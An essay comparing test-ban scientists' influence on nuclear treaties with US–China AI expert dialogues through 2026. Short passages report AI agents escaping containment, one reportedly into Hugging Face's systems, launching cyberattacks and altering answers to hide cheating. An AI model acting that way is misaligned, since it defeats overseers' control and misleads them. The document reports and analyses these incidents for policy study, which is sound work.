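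NRDC reported that several important moderates, including Les Aspin, saw the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. NRDC was raising money for the project, and Paine had written the measure, so both had reason to credit the stations. In February, before the agreement existed, the House had passed a non-binding resolution calling for new test-ban talks. The stations probably won over some wavering members, but much of the majority already existed.

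The House repeatedly passed the cut-off, but the Senate kept rejecting it. Paine joined Senator Edward Kennedy's staff and tried for two years to get it through. He got a compromise in which Reagan agreed to negotiate in stages, starting with verification of the 1974 treaty. Kennedy's office also secured a programme requiring the Energy Department to study how to maintain the stockpile without explosions.

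By 1992 the Soviet Union had dissolved, Russia was observing a moratorium that Gorbachev had declared in October 1991, and France had suspended its tests. Congress attached a moratorium to a spending bill that also funded a particle accelerator in Texas, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in October 1992, a month before an election. The law stopped American tests for nine months, then allowed up to fifteen, mainly to check safety features. It prohibited testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. Von Hippel and colleagues point out that it also required the government to start negotiating a full ban.

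The fifteen tests suggest that the monitoring had shifted the debate in Congress, which was now bargaining over whether American warheads were safe, and much less over whether the Soviets could cheat. Velikhov had noticed in 1989 that the administration was turning to arguments about reliability. The seismologists had weakened the best-known objection to a ban, and the ban's opponents moved to another one. The end of the Cold War better explains why the Senate finally agreed. As Evangelista's account would predict, the Soviet leadership approved the scientists' agreement in six weeks, while the American moratorium took six years to get from the House to the president's desk.

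### The Group of Scientific Experts

Meanwhile, an official body in Geneva was designing the monitoring system that a full ban would need. The disarmament conference there had created this body, the Group of Scientific Experts, in 1976 on a Swedish proposal. Governments appointed its members, mostly seismologists, from both blocs and from neutral countries, and Ola Dahlman of Sweden chaired it from 1982. The group was instructed to work out how countries could exchange seismic data, and to leave governments to judge whether the result was good enough to police a ban, the question that had caused so much trouble in 1958.

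The group tried out its designs in three technical tests:

| Date | What the group tried |
|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | Stations in more than thirty countries sent summary measurements, such as the arrival times of waves, over the links that weather services use. |
| April–June 1991 | Stations also sent full recordings, and data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington worked out where the events had occurred. |
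| From January 1995 | The main stations sent data continuously to a single prototype centre near Washington, which asked other stations for more when it needed it. |

These tests exposed practical faults that conference papers would not have revealed, and they trained people in dozens of countries to run the equipment. They did not bring a ban any closer. The group met through the worst years of the early 1980s, probably because taking part committed nobody to anything. The Soviet Union agreed to exchange full recordings routinely only under Gorbachev, so the official experts had to wait for the same political change that let NRDC into Kazakhstan.

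Negotiations on a full ban began in 1994, and the 1996 treaty adopted the basic design that the group had spent years preparing, with 50 primary seismic stations that transmit continuously, 120 auxiliary stations that send data on request, and an international data centre, now in Vienna. Negotiators added other networks to detect radioactive debris and sound waves in the air and the sea. The 170 seismic stations are about as many as the control posts the experts of 1958 had recommended, but the host countries run them, and no foreign staff live there.

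## Did scientific advisers decide the zero-yield ban?

When negotiations on a full ban began in Geneva in 1994, the United States had not decided how large a nuclear explosion a "comprehensive" treaty should still allow. For eighteen months, American diplomats asked for an exemption for explosions equivalent to up to four pounds of TNT. In 1995 the Defense Department wanted a limit of 500 tons, about 250,000 times as much. President Clinton chose a zero limit on 11 August 1995, a week after scientists with access to secret weapons data had told the government it could accept a complete ban.

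### What a small test can show

A modern warhead goes off in steps. Ordinary high explosive crushes a hollow shell of plutonium, which starts a nuclear chain reaction. The heat ignites a little deuterium and tritium gas inside the shell, and neutrons from the gas split much more of the plutonium, which designers call boosting. This first stage, the primary, then sets off a larger second stage. A smaller test reaches fewer of these steps.

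| Largest explosion allowed | What a test could check | Who wanted this limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | How plutonium behaves under pressure, without a chain reaction | France from 10 August 1995, Clinton from the next day |
| 4 pounds | Whether a warhead stays safe if its explosive goes off at one point by accident | American negotiators until August 1995 |
| Tens of tons | Part of the chain reaction before boosting | Russia |
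| 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites | The Defense Department |
| Over 10 kilotons | The full primary and the start of the second stage | Nobody, unless a serious fault forced a country to leave the treaty |

Robert Bell, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, explained the Pentagon's reasoning in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). Every agency agreed that the United States would not need to test once it had a full programme for maintaining warheads without testing, which would take about ten years. The Pentagon worried that a serious fault might turn up before then. If engineers had to remake an essential warhead, they would want to test the new version at least as far as boosting, which meant a yield of about 500 tons. Bell called this an "extremely narrow contingency".

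### What JASON concluded

JASON is a group of independent scientists, many of them university physicists, who hold security clearances and advise the US government. In 1995 the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell led a JASON study of the question for the Energy Department. His thirteen co-authors included John Richter and John Kammerdiener of Los Alamos and Seymour Sack of Livermore, who had designed nuclear weapons, and Robert Peurifoy, a former vice-president of Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the warheads' electronics. Unlike Bethe's 1958 panel, which had no seismologist, Drell's included people who had done the work they were judging.

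The advisers had to decide how much the United States could trust the weapons it planned to keep, and whether tests below one kiloton would increase that trust. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) expressed high confidence in all of these weapons, based on more than 1,000 American tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous twenty years.

They saw little use in the four-pound tests that American diplomats had been defending. To keep the yield so low, designers would have to change the primary so drastically that the test would reveal little about small changes in the real weapon. Tests of up to 100 tons would give a partial and possibly misleading picture. Tests of 500 tons would be useful only if they continued indefinitely, because engineers would go on replacing parts after the last permitted test. But allowing that was "tantamount to remaking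 a CTBT into a threshold test ban treaty".

The panel also weakened the Pentagon's argument about emergencies. It said that if a fault was bad enough to destroy confidence in a warhead, a 500-ton test might not prove the repair, and engineers might need a test of more than 10 kilotons. The Pentagon was therefore asking for an exemption that would be very hard to negotiate and might be too small for the emergency it had in mind.

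Drell and colleagues made their findings conditional on the government paying steadily to maintain the weapons and on engineers resisting "improvements" that might make the weapons less reliable. The treaty also had to let a country withdraw to protect its supreme national interests, and the United States should say it was ready to withdraw on those grounds. The panel assumed that the United States would develop no new designs, so an official who wanted new warheads could accept all its findings and still want to test.

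### From the study to the announcement

The administration had begun seriously discussing the exemption in late May 1995. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had just extended it indefinitely and agreed to complete a test ban by 1996, and France had a new president, Jacques Chirac. Drell's panel dated its summary 3 August. The next day a senator quoted it out of context to support spending on four-pound tests, and the Energy Department released the full summary. On 10 August France announced that it would accept a zero-yield ban after one last series of tests in the Pacific, and Clinton made his decision that night.

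The Independent reported that Clinton had overruled his Pentagon advisers. Bell denied this and said that all the relevant agencies had unanimously recommended a zero-yield ban. Both accounts can be roughly right, because the Pentagon did not get its exemption, but Clinton promised that he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a critical warhead.

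The scientists narrowed the choice by dismissing the smallest tests, which left little technical reason to exempt anything much below 500 tons. But Bell gave a diplomatic reason for rejecting 500 tons: the chances of getting other countries to agree were "very remote", since any one of them could block a treaty at Geneva. The promise to withdraw resembles the panel's last recommendation, but such clauses are standard in arms treaties and officials may have thought of it themselves. The advisers probably made a zero-yield ban much easier to defend, particularly to the Pentagon, without being the main reason Clinton wanted it. Minutes of the discussions between May and August would show whether the Pentagon gave way because of the study.

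### Replacing tests

A test showed directly whether a weapon worked, but under stockpile stewardship scientists have to infer this from other evidence. Engineers take apart sample warheads, look for signs of ageing, and repair or replace parts. Physicists study implosions with X-rays and carry out subcritical experiments, in which high explosive squeezes plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. In *Subcritical Experiments* (1997), Drell, Dyson and colleagues reviewed the plans for the first two of these experiments, Holog and Rebound, in Nevada. Scientists then simulate the whole explosion on computers and check the simulations against the experiments and the records of past tests.

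Much of this work protects a warhead's performance margin, the difference between the lowest yield its primary might give and the lowest that will set off the second stage. If a primary should give at least 7 kilotons and needs to give 5, its margin is 2 kilotons, and losing half a kiloton to ageing won't stop the second stage from going off. Engineers can also widen the margin by adding boost gas or renewing it more often. The gas contains tritium, half of which decays in about twelve years, so a warhead refilled every five years always has at least about three-quarters of its original tritium, while one refilled every ten can fall to 57 per cent.

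Each year, the secretaries of defense and energy must certify that the weapons are still safe and reliable, on advice from the laboratory directors and others. Clinton's promise to withdraw depends on that judgement, so the directors have some say over whether the United States stays in the treaty. This arrangement also gives Congress a reason to keep the laboratories well funded.

### What the laboratories got

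The laboratories had made their terms fairly clear two years before Drell's study, when they sought approval in the spring of 1993 for all fifteen tests that the 1992 law allowed, including three for Britain. Clinton's new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, refused to sign until she had heard from outsiders as well. She invited von Hippel and Drell, among others, to a meeting that von Hippel describes in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019).

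The law permitted safety tests only for adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. The laboratories proposed only one new feature, a less sensitive explosive for submarine missiles, and the Navy had already turned it down. The laboratories also did not seem to have specific worries about reliability. Drell still favoured testing, because he thought the Senate would not approve a ban without the directors' support.

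When it was clear that O'Leary was not convinced, von Hippel recalls, Albert Narath, the director of Sandia, said in effect that if the laboratories got as much money for not testing as for testing, "we could see it your way". O'Leary then recommended against any tests. Von Hippel heard that the defense secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all opposed her, but Clinton took her side. On 3 July 1993 Clinton announced that the weapons were safe and reliable. He admitted that more tests could improve them somewhat, but said testing would do too much harm to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

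Von Hippel opposed testing and was recalling Narath's words 26 years later, so the quotation may not be exact. But later events fit his account. When von Hippel joined the White House staff that September, he found an official enforcing a minimum weapons budget of $3.6 billion a year. Each director also named facilities that were essential to his support for a ban. Los Alamos got a machine for taking X-ray films of implosions, Sandia got a microsystems complex, and Livermore got a laser facility that cost $3.5 billion. By 2019 the United States was spending well more on its nuclear weapons programme than it had during the Cold War, although it had about 80 per cent fewer weapons in service. Von Hippel blames stewardship for only part of the increase.

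The influence of money is hard to separate from that of evidence, because Drell's panel considered a well-funded programme essential whether or not small tests continued. Its conclusions therefore depended on some of the spending. The laser facility looks more like a payment, since some officials thought the country no longer needed Livermore and the laser helped to keep it open. Most likely the evidence convinced O'Leary that the country could stop testing, and the money persuaded the directors not to fight her. The Joint Chiefs had struck a similar bargain in 1963, but got more underground tests in return for their consent.

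### Secret advice and foreign contacts

Drell's panel could read the test history of each warhead, which no Pugwash meeting could have done, so it could answer the Pentagon with the same kind of evidence. It also fits Haas's idea of an epistemic community better than the scientists of 1959 did, because weapons designers and supporters of a ban signed the same findings. But its full report was classified, so the public could judge only a short summary, and foreign governments had even less reason to trust its findings. The panel could advise Clinton on what the United States could safely give up, but it could not persuade Russia to drop its demand to allow tests with yields of tens of tons.

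Von Hippel tried both kinds of influence in the autumn of 1993, when American satellites spotted China preparing a test. He sent the president's science adviser a memorandum arguing that the United States should not test in response. He also knew Hu Side, the head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, from arms control seminars in Beijing, and got an email to him urging him not to go ahead. China tested anyway on 5 October. The United States did not test in response, but Clinton had other reasons for restraint, so the memorandum may have made no difference.

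Contacts abroad achieved more when both countries stood to gain. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that his country dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Von Hippel and colleagues, who helped organise the workshops, report that the resulting deal used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads. The two kinds of influence on the test ban came one after the other. Joint monitoring in Kazakhstan helped the campaign that led to the 1992 law, and the law then made the administration ask whether it could manage without tests.

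### The Senate's rejection

Despite the bargain with the laboratories, the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority, but only 48 senators voted for it and 51 voted against, including 50 of the 54 Republicans. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona had secretly collected promises to oppose it, and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, left little time for debate. Kyl had questioned the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore about the treaty two years before the vote, and *Senate Hearing 105-267* reprints their answers.

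Opponents doubted that the laboratories could maintain the weapons and that anyone could detect cheating. The second objection was harder to answer, because Clinton had admitted that existing instruments could not reliably detect very small tests. In 1995 the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* had cited Drell's panel to argue that a ban on such tests would need on-site monitors. The panel was discussing a treaty that permitted very small tests, and it had not studied monitoring in detail. But the difficulty is much the same under a zero limit, since a four-pound explosion is equally hard to detect under either treaty.

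The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the technical questions in 2002 and 2012 and, according to von Hippel, concluded that a ban's limits on new weapons far outweighed anything a country could gain from very small secret tests. By 2008 most of the American weapons establishment had come to believe that it could maintain existing designs indefinitely without testing, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

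### The ban in late 2026

States have mostly kept to the ban even though the treaty is not in force. Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, most recently in 2017. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). But it cannot take effect until 44 specific states ratify it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

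In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department does the testing, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. The next month 168 countries voted for a UN resolution supporting the test ban treaty, and only the United States voted against it (IPS, *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2025). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in September 2026 that the administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive test that year, though he believed it was still exploring the option.

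American officials say other countries are already cheating. The State Department has claimed since 2019 that Russia carried out experiments with some nuclear yield. In February 2026 it accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to muffle it. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, report that the evidence was a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded in Kazakhstan, which an American official called a "probable explosion". China denies the charge.

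Seismology cannot settle the dispute. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's monitoring network, detected two tiny tremors twelve seconds apart, far weaker than those from a 500-ton explosion, roughly the smallest nuclear test it can identify. By the formula for eastern Kazakhstan, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons, but seismologists derived that formula from much larger explosions at another site, and decoupling could hide a more powerful test. If the findings of Drell and colleagues also apply to Chinese designs, a 5-ton test would teach designers little. But Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that American officials also accuse China of preparing tests of hundreds of tons, and tests of that size might show whether boosting works.

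If the treaty were in force, inspectors could request access to the site. Because it is not, governments would have to arrange visits themselves. Drell's panel noted in 1995 that monitors at a test site could measure neutrons without learning secrets about a bomb's design. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's subcritical experiments. By October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*).

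## What expert networks on AI exist and what have they produced?

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. By then, academics and former officials from the two countries had been discussing AI for four and a half years, and some of the field's best-known scientists had been meeting about it for seven months. Governments have since set up their own expert bodies. Yaqi Li surveys many of these groups in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a China Focus prize essay written before official talks resumed in 2026. Li argues that cooperation between researchers grew while cooperation between the two governments collapsed.

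### The scientists' dialogues and their red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the AI expert network most like Pugwash. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, convenes them. Like most unofficial work between the United States and China, they depend on private foundations for funding. The participants include three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing: Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who work in Canada, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group has met five times since October 2023, first at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

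In Beijing in March 2024 the scientists agreed on five "red lines": nobody should build AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, help build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. Six months later in Venice they described how governments could enforce these limits, in a statement that Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would test each model against early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest it is nearing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model crossed one, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the design makes harm unlikely, and the government could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. An international body would check that each country was running the scheme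 properly, and countries could deny market access to those that broke the rules. The scientists also wanted research funds for safety and verification that would eventually equal a third of all spending on AI research and development.

No government has adopted this whole scheme, and companies have built systems that arguably cross the line on cyberattacks. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with the risk that AI systems will deceive people, which was already on the Beijing list.

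Gardels compares the dialogues to Pugwash, which he says "proved influential" in the Partial Test Ban Treaty and several later agreements. His list is close to the one Millionshchikov drew up in 1972 to defend his budget, and the claim that Pugwash influenced the test ban is no stronger now than it was then. Gardels also co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. His comparison fairly describes how the scientists meet, but it is poor evidence that such meetings lead to treaties.

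### Assessments and a research agenda

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides the secretariat. About a hundred experts contribute, and nominees of some thirty governments, including China's, advise them. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. They describe risks and the evidence for them but don't recommend policies. UNSCEAR also mostly avoided recommending policies.

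The report has reached people who advise the Chinese government. On 13 May 2026, the day Trump arrived in Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, cited it to argue that managing AI's risks had become a global problem. In September, Xiao Qian, who helps to direct a security studies centre at Tsinghua, used the report's three categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risks) as an agenda for the official talks. Advisers on both sides now have a common description of the problem that neither government wrote, though these examples don't show that any minister changed his mind.

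The UN General Assembly created a second assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and are to summarise the evidence every year. The panel has a wider mandate than Bengio's group, but the Trump administration is unlikely to follow its guidance. A month after the vote, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

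The Singapore Consensus, published in mid-2025, lists research priorities. It came out of a conference hosted by the government of Singapore, and 88 people from 11 countries signed it, including Chinese and American researchers. It groups the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems already in use. The signatories spoke for themselves, so the document doesn't commit any government to funding the research. It is probably the widest agreement between Chinese and American scientists, perhaps because people commit to less by signing a list of research topics than by signing other kinds of agreement.

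### Unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Nearly forty experts have taken part in twelve rounds. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation pay for it, so neither government can end it by cutting its funding. Its most tangible product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, first published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. According to China Focus, the glossary is more precise than anything the American government has produced, but there is no way to get its definitions into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes American technical standards.

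Ryan Hass and David Edelman, two American participants who used to work in government, discussed the dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or fifty-page studies, so outsiders can explore ideas for them while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Hass said some rounds seemed to achieve nothing and others moved quickly.

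Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites a count of twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, not all of which involve Americans. The count comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works with Western institutes. Kimmel also asked seven former US officials and six people from the Track II and AI safety fields to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every topic.

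Kimmel's sample was small, with only thirteen people, all acquaintances or referrals. Still, the difference fits what China Focus reports about Washington, where the experts who attend Track II meetings and those who brief Congress on competition with China largely work in separate professional circles. Chinese participants, by contrast, are closer to their government, so Western colleagues wonder whether they are hearing a scholar's opinion or an official line, much as Americans wondered about the Soviet members of Pugwash.

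### The government institutes

Several governments have created institutes to test advanced AI models. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China, linked these institutes in a network. Member governments fund the work, and the network mainly compares testing methods. In December 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Chinese researchers launched their own counterpart in February 2025, which brings together universities, research institutes and two agencies with direct government ties.

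These institutes are the clearest example of experts entering government. Jade Leung, who had worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, became chief technology officer of the British institute and brought ideas she had developed in cross-border research. This fits Haas's account of how an epistemic community makes its influence last. But it happened inside one Western country that had already decided it wanted such an institute.

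There are signs that testers in China and the United States can agree on results without belonging to the same network. Shanghai AI Lab built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's (Singer, 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). One executive's remark is weak evidence, but it is more encouraging than the seismologists' meeting of 1959, when each delegation defended its own country's instrument.

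### The official talks

The first official meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. By Singer's account, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, which left each side expecting a different agenda. The Soviet and American governments had also read the invitation to the 1958 conference differently, but the scientists there had seven weeks to overcome the misunderstanding.

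That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia's newsletter, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks for this agreement, but Singer says the talks produced no meaningful progress. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen to start. The two sides discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue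 within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), and neither announcement mentions any scientists.

Later that week, at a summit in Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The White House said both sides had agreed on the new name. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained which incidents would qualify or what it would have to tell the other.

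A channel is useful only if somebody answers. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the American defense secretary tried an existing crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. The September summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The official track may also help the unofficial ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that it gives the Chinese side a "green light from the top" to start talking (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

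In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the most specific result in a television interview the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. Unlike the first rule, the second might not cover a drone choosing a target. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither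 side has explained how the understanding would work.

### Can any official commitment be traced to the experts?

No public document or participant's account has yet shown that an expert network caused any of these steps. Experts had called for several of them beforehand, but each has at least one other plausible origin.

| Official step | What experts had proposed | Another possible origin |
|---|---|---|
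| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | No published proposal that participants credit with the result | The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review had already adopted a similar rule for American forces in 2022 |
| Return to official talks, May 2026 | Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for this at Davos in January | Alarm about what new models could do to computer security |
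| Incident channel, September 2026 | The Venice statement asked for incident reporting in 2024, and Chinese scholars proposed a channel in May 2026 | Bessent pressed for it, and the Cold War hotline was a familiar model |
| Exchange on testing, expected from November 2026 | Singer proposed it in May and Xiao in September | American orders on AI security in June already emphasised testing |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggested in May extending the nuclear understanding to other nuclear powers | The leaders could have extended the 2024 understanding themselves |

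The incident channel is the experts' best case for having influenced policy. On 3 September Xiao suggested that the two governments begin with designated "AI emergency contact points" between their agencies, and the White House announced the channel 22 days later. She had already argued for communication about AI incidents in May. But Bessent concentrated on the channel at the talks before the summit, and no public evidence connects his interest to her articles or to the Track II meetings. Xiao may also have known what her own government was considering. An article by a well-connected Chinese scholar can prepare readers for a decision that officials have already made. Krige raised the same difficulty about Wiesner.

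The models themselves may have done more to change officials' minds. By May 2026, systems such as Claude Mythos had found security flaws that human experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had warned that AI could attack American banks on a large scale. This would explain why a treasury secretary took charge of the subject. Something similar happened in 1954, when the contamination of the *Lucky Dragon* alarmed political leaders before the scientists had published much. Trump also had domestic reasons to announce something, since prominent people in technology and politics were calling for stricter regulation in September.

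The absence of evidence is not conclusive, because Track II offers governments deniability. An official who took an idea from a Brookings–Tsinghua meeting would have little reason to record its source. Historians learned how Rotblat's 1960 letter travelled through Moscow only after the Party's files opened three decades later.

But the participants would benefit from reporting a success, and they have not reported one. In July 2026, Hass asked Edelman how he would answer people who doubt that outsiders can advance these discussions. Edelman explained what such dialogues are good for but named no policy that had come from theirs in seven years of meetings.

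## Could AI researchers do what the test-ban scientists did?

The Pugwash conferences were five years old when the black-box proposal reached Khrushchev and Kennedy, and the treaty the two governments signed a year later did not use the boxes. So the AI networks are too new for their record to show much about what they might achieve. It is more useful to ask whether AI researchers have the advantages that helped the test-ban scientists, and whether they face obstacles that the earlier scientists did not.

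### Reasons to expect influence

Haas expected leaders to turn to experts after a shock, and there were several shocks in 2026. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* describes AI agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. Bengio is one of the AI companies' best-known critics, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Council much the same warning. Governments may soon have to act on such warnings. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. To do that, officials will need somebody to tell them which systems are dangerous.

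American and Chinese researchers also know each other's work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that they write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' main foreign partner, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. At Geneva in 1959, each delegation defended its own country's seismograph. AI researchers who have learned from the same papers and can run the same test on the same public model should find it easier to agree on the results.

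AI researchers could also start working on verification before any treaty exists. Bucknall and colleagues compared four kinds of joint work by how much a rival could learn from them, and thought verification methods and shared safety protocols were the least risky. A verification method checks a claim that both sides already know about, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, and need not reveal how to build a better model. Tests for dangerous abilities are riskier to share because they may draw on secret knowledge of weapons.

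Joint work on verification still has risks. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security, and a partner could hide a flaw in the verification software and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying people to find the flaws. Bengio is a co-author and another co-author works for the Safe AI Forum, so they have an interest in cooperation, but they are candid about its risks.

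*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) and others cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent. It is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the governments ran it fourteen years after signing the treaty it was meant to help verify, when Gorbachev had already accepted foreign inspectors. The American seismologists who went to Kazakhstan in 1986 are a better model, because they began while one of the two governments was refusing to negotiate. But they could measure the ground with their own instruments, without anyone having to show them a bomb.

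Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make the most direct argument from the nuclear history in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Both work at an American national laboratory. They draw on Adler, Haas and Pugwash to argue that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research on military AI. They admit that their main premise, that arms control has worked, may be wrong. They say very little about how Pugwash influenced anyone, but their discussion of the technical obstacles is more useful.

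### Haas's criteria

Whether AI researchers form an epistemic community depends on who counts as an AI researcher. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues found that the AI safety field had become such a community, with close-knit networks, its own jargon and considerable influence on policy for its size. They also saw a risk that its members would all come to think alike. AI research as a whole is much larger and more varied.

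**Values.** The safety specialists that Ahmed and colleagues studied largely share an outlook drawn from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. The wider field shares mainly a belief that AI is worth having. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers, 87 per cent of whom said the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks. On this criterion, the field as a whole resembles Haas's economists, who share methods but not values.

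**Causal beliefs.** Two large surveys seem to contradict each other. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half the researchers who answered a 2023 survey put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5 per cent or more. But when O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents in mid-2024 what worried them most about AI, only 3 per cent named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use, the most common answer.

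Both results can be true. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and only about one in twenty of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Reading about AI safety may make experts more worried, or experts who are already worried may be more likely to read about it. These explanations have opposite implications for whether the field will come to agree, and one survey isn't enough to tell them apart.

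There is more agreement about what makes the risk larger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress was more dangerous because it left less time to adapt. The median expert gave a 1 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress was slow, and 5 per cent if it was rapid. The forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into protecting people before a catastrophe on that scale, which is partly a political question.

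All of this is weak evidence about China. O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey in English, and only about 300 respondents worked in China, 8 per cent of those who said where they worked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out what researchers around the world agree on, is the best evidence of agreement across the two countries. But people can agree that a question needs research while expecting quite different answers.

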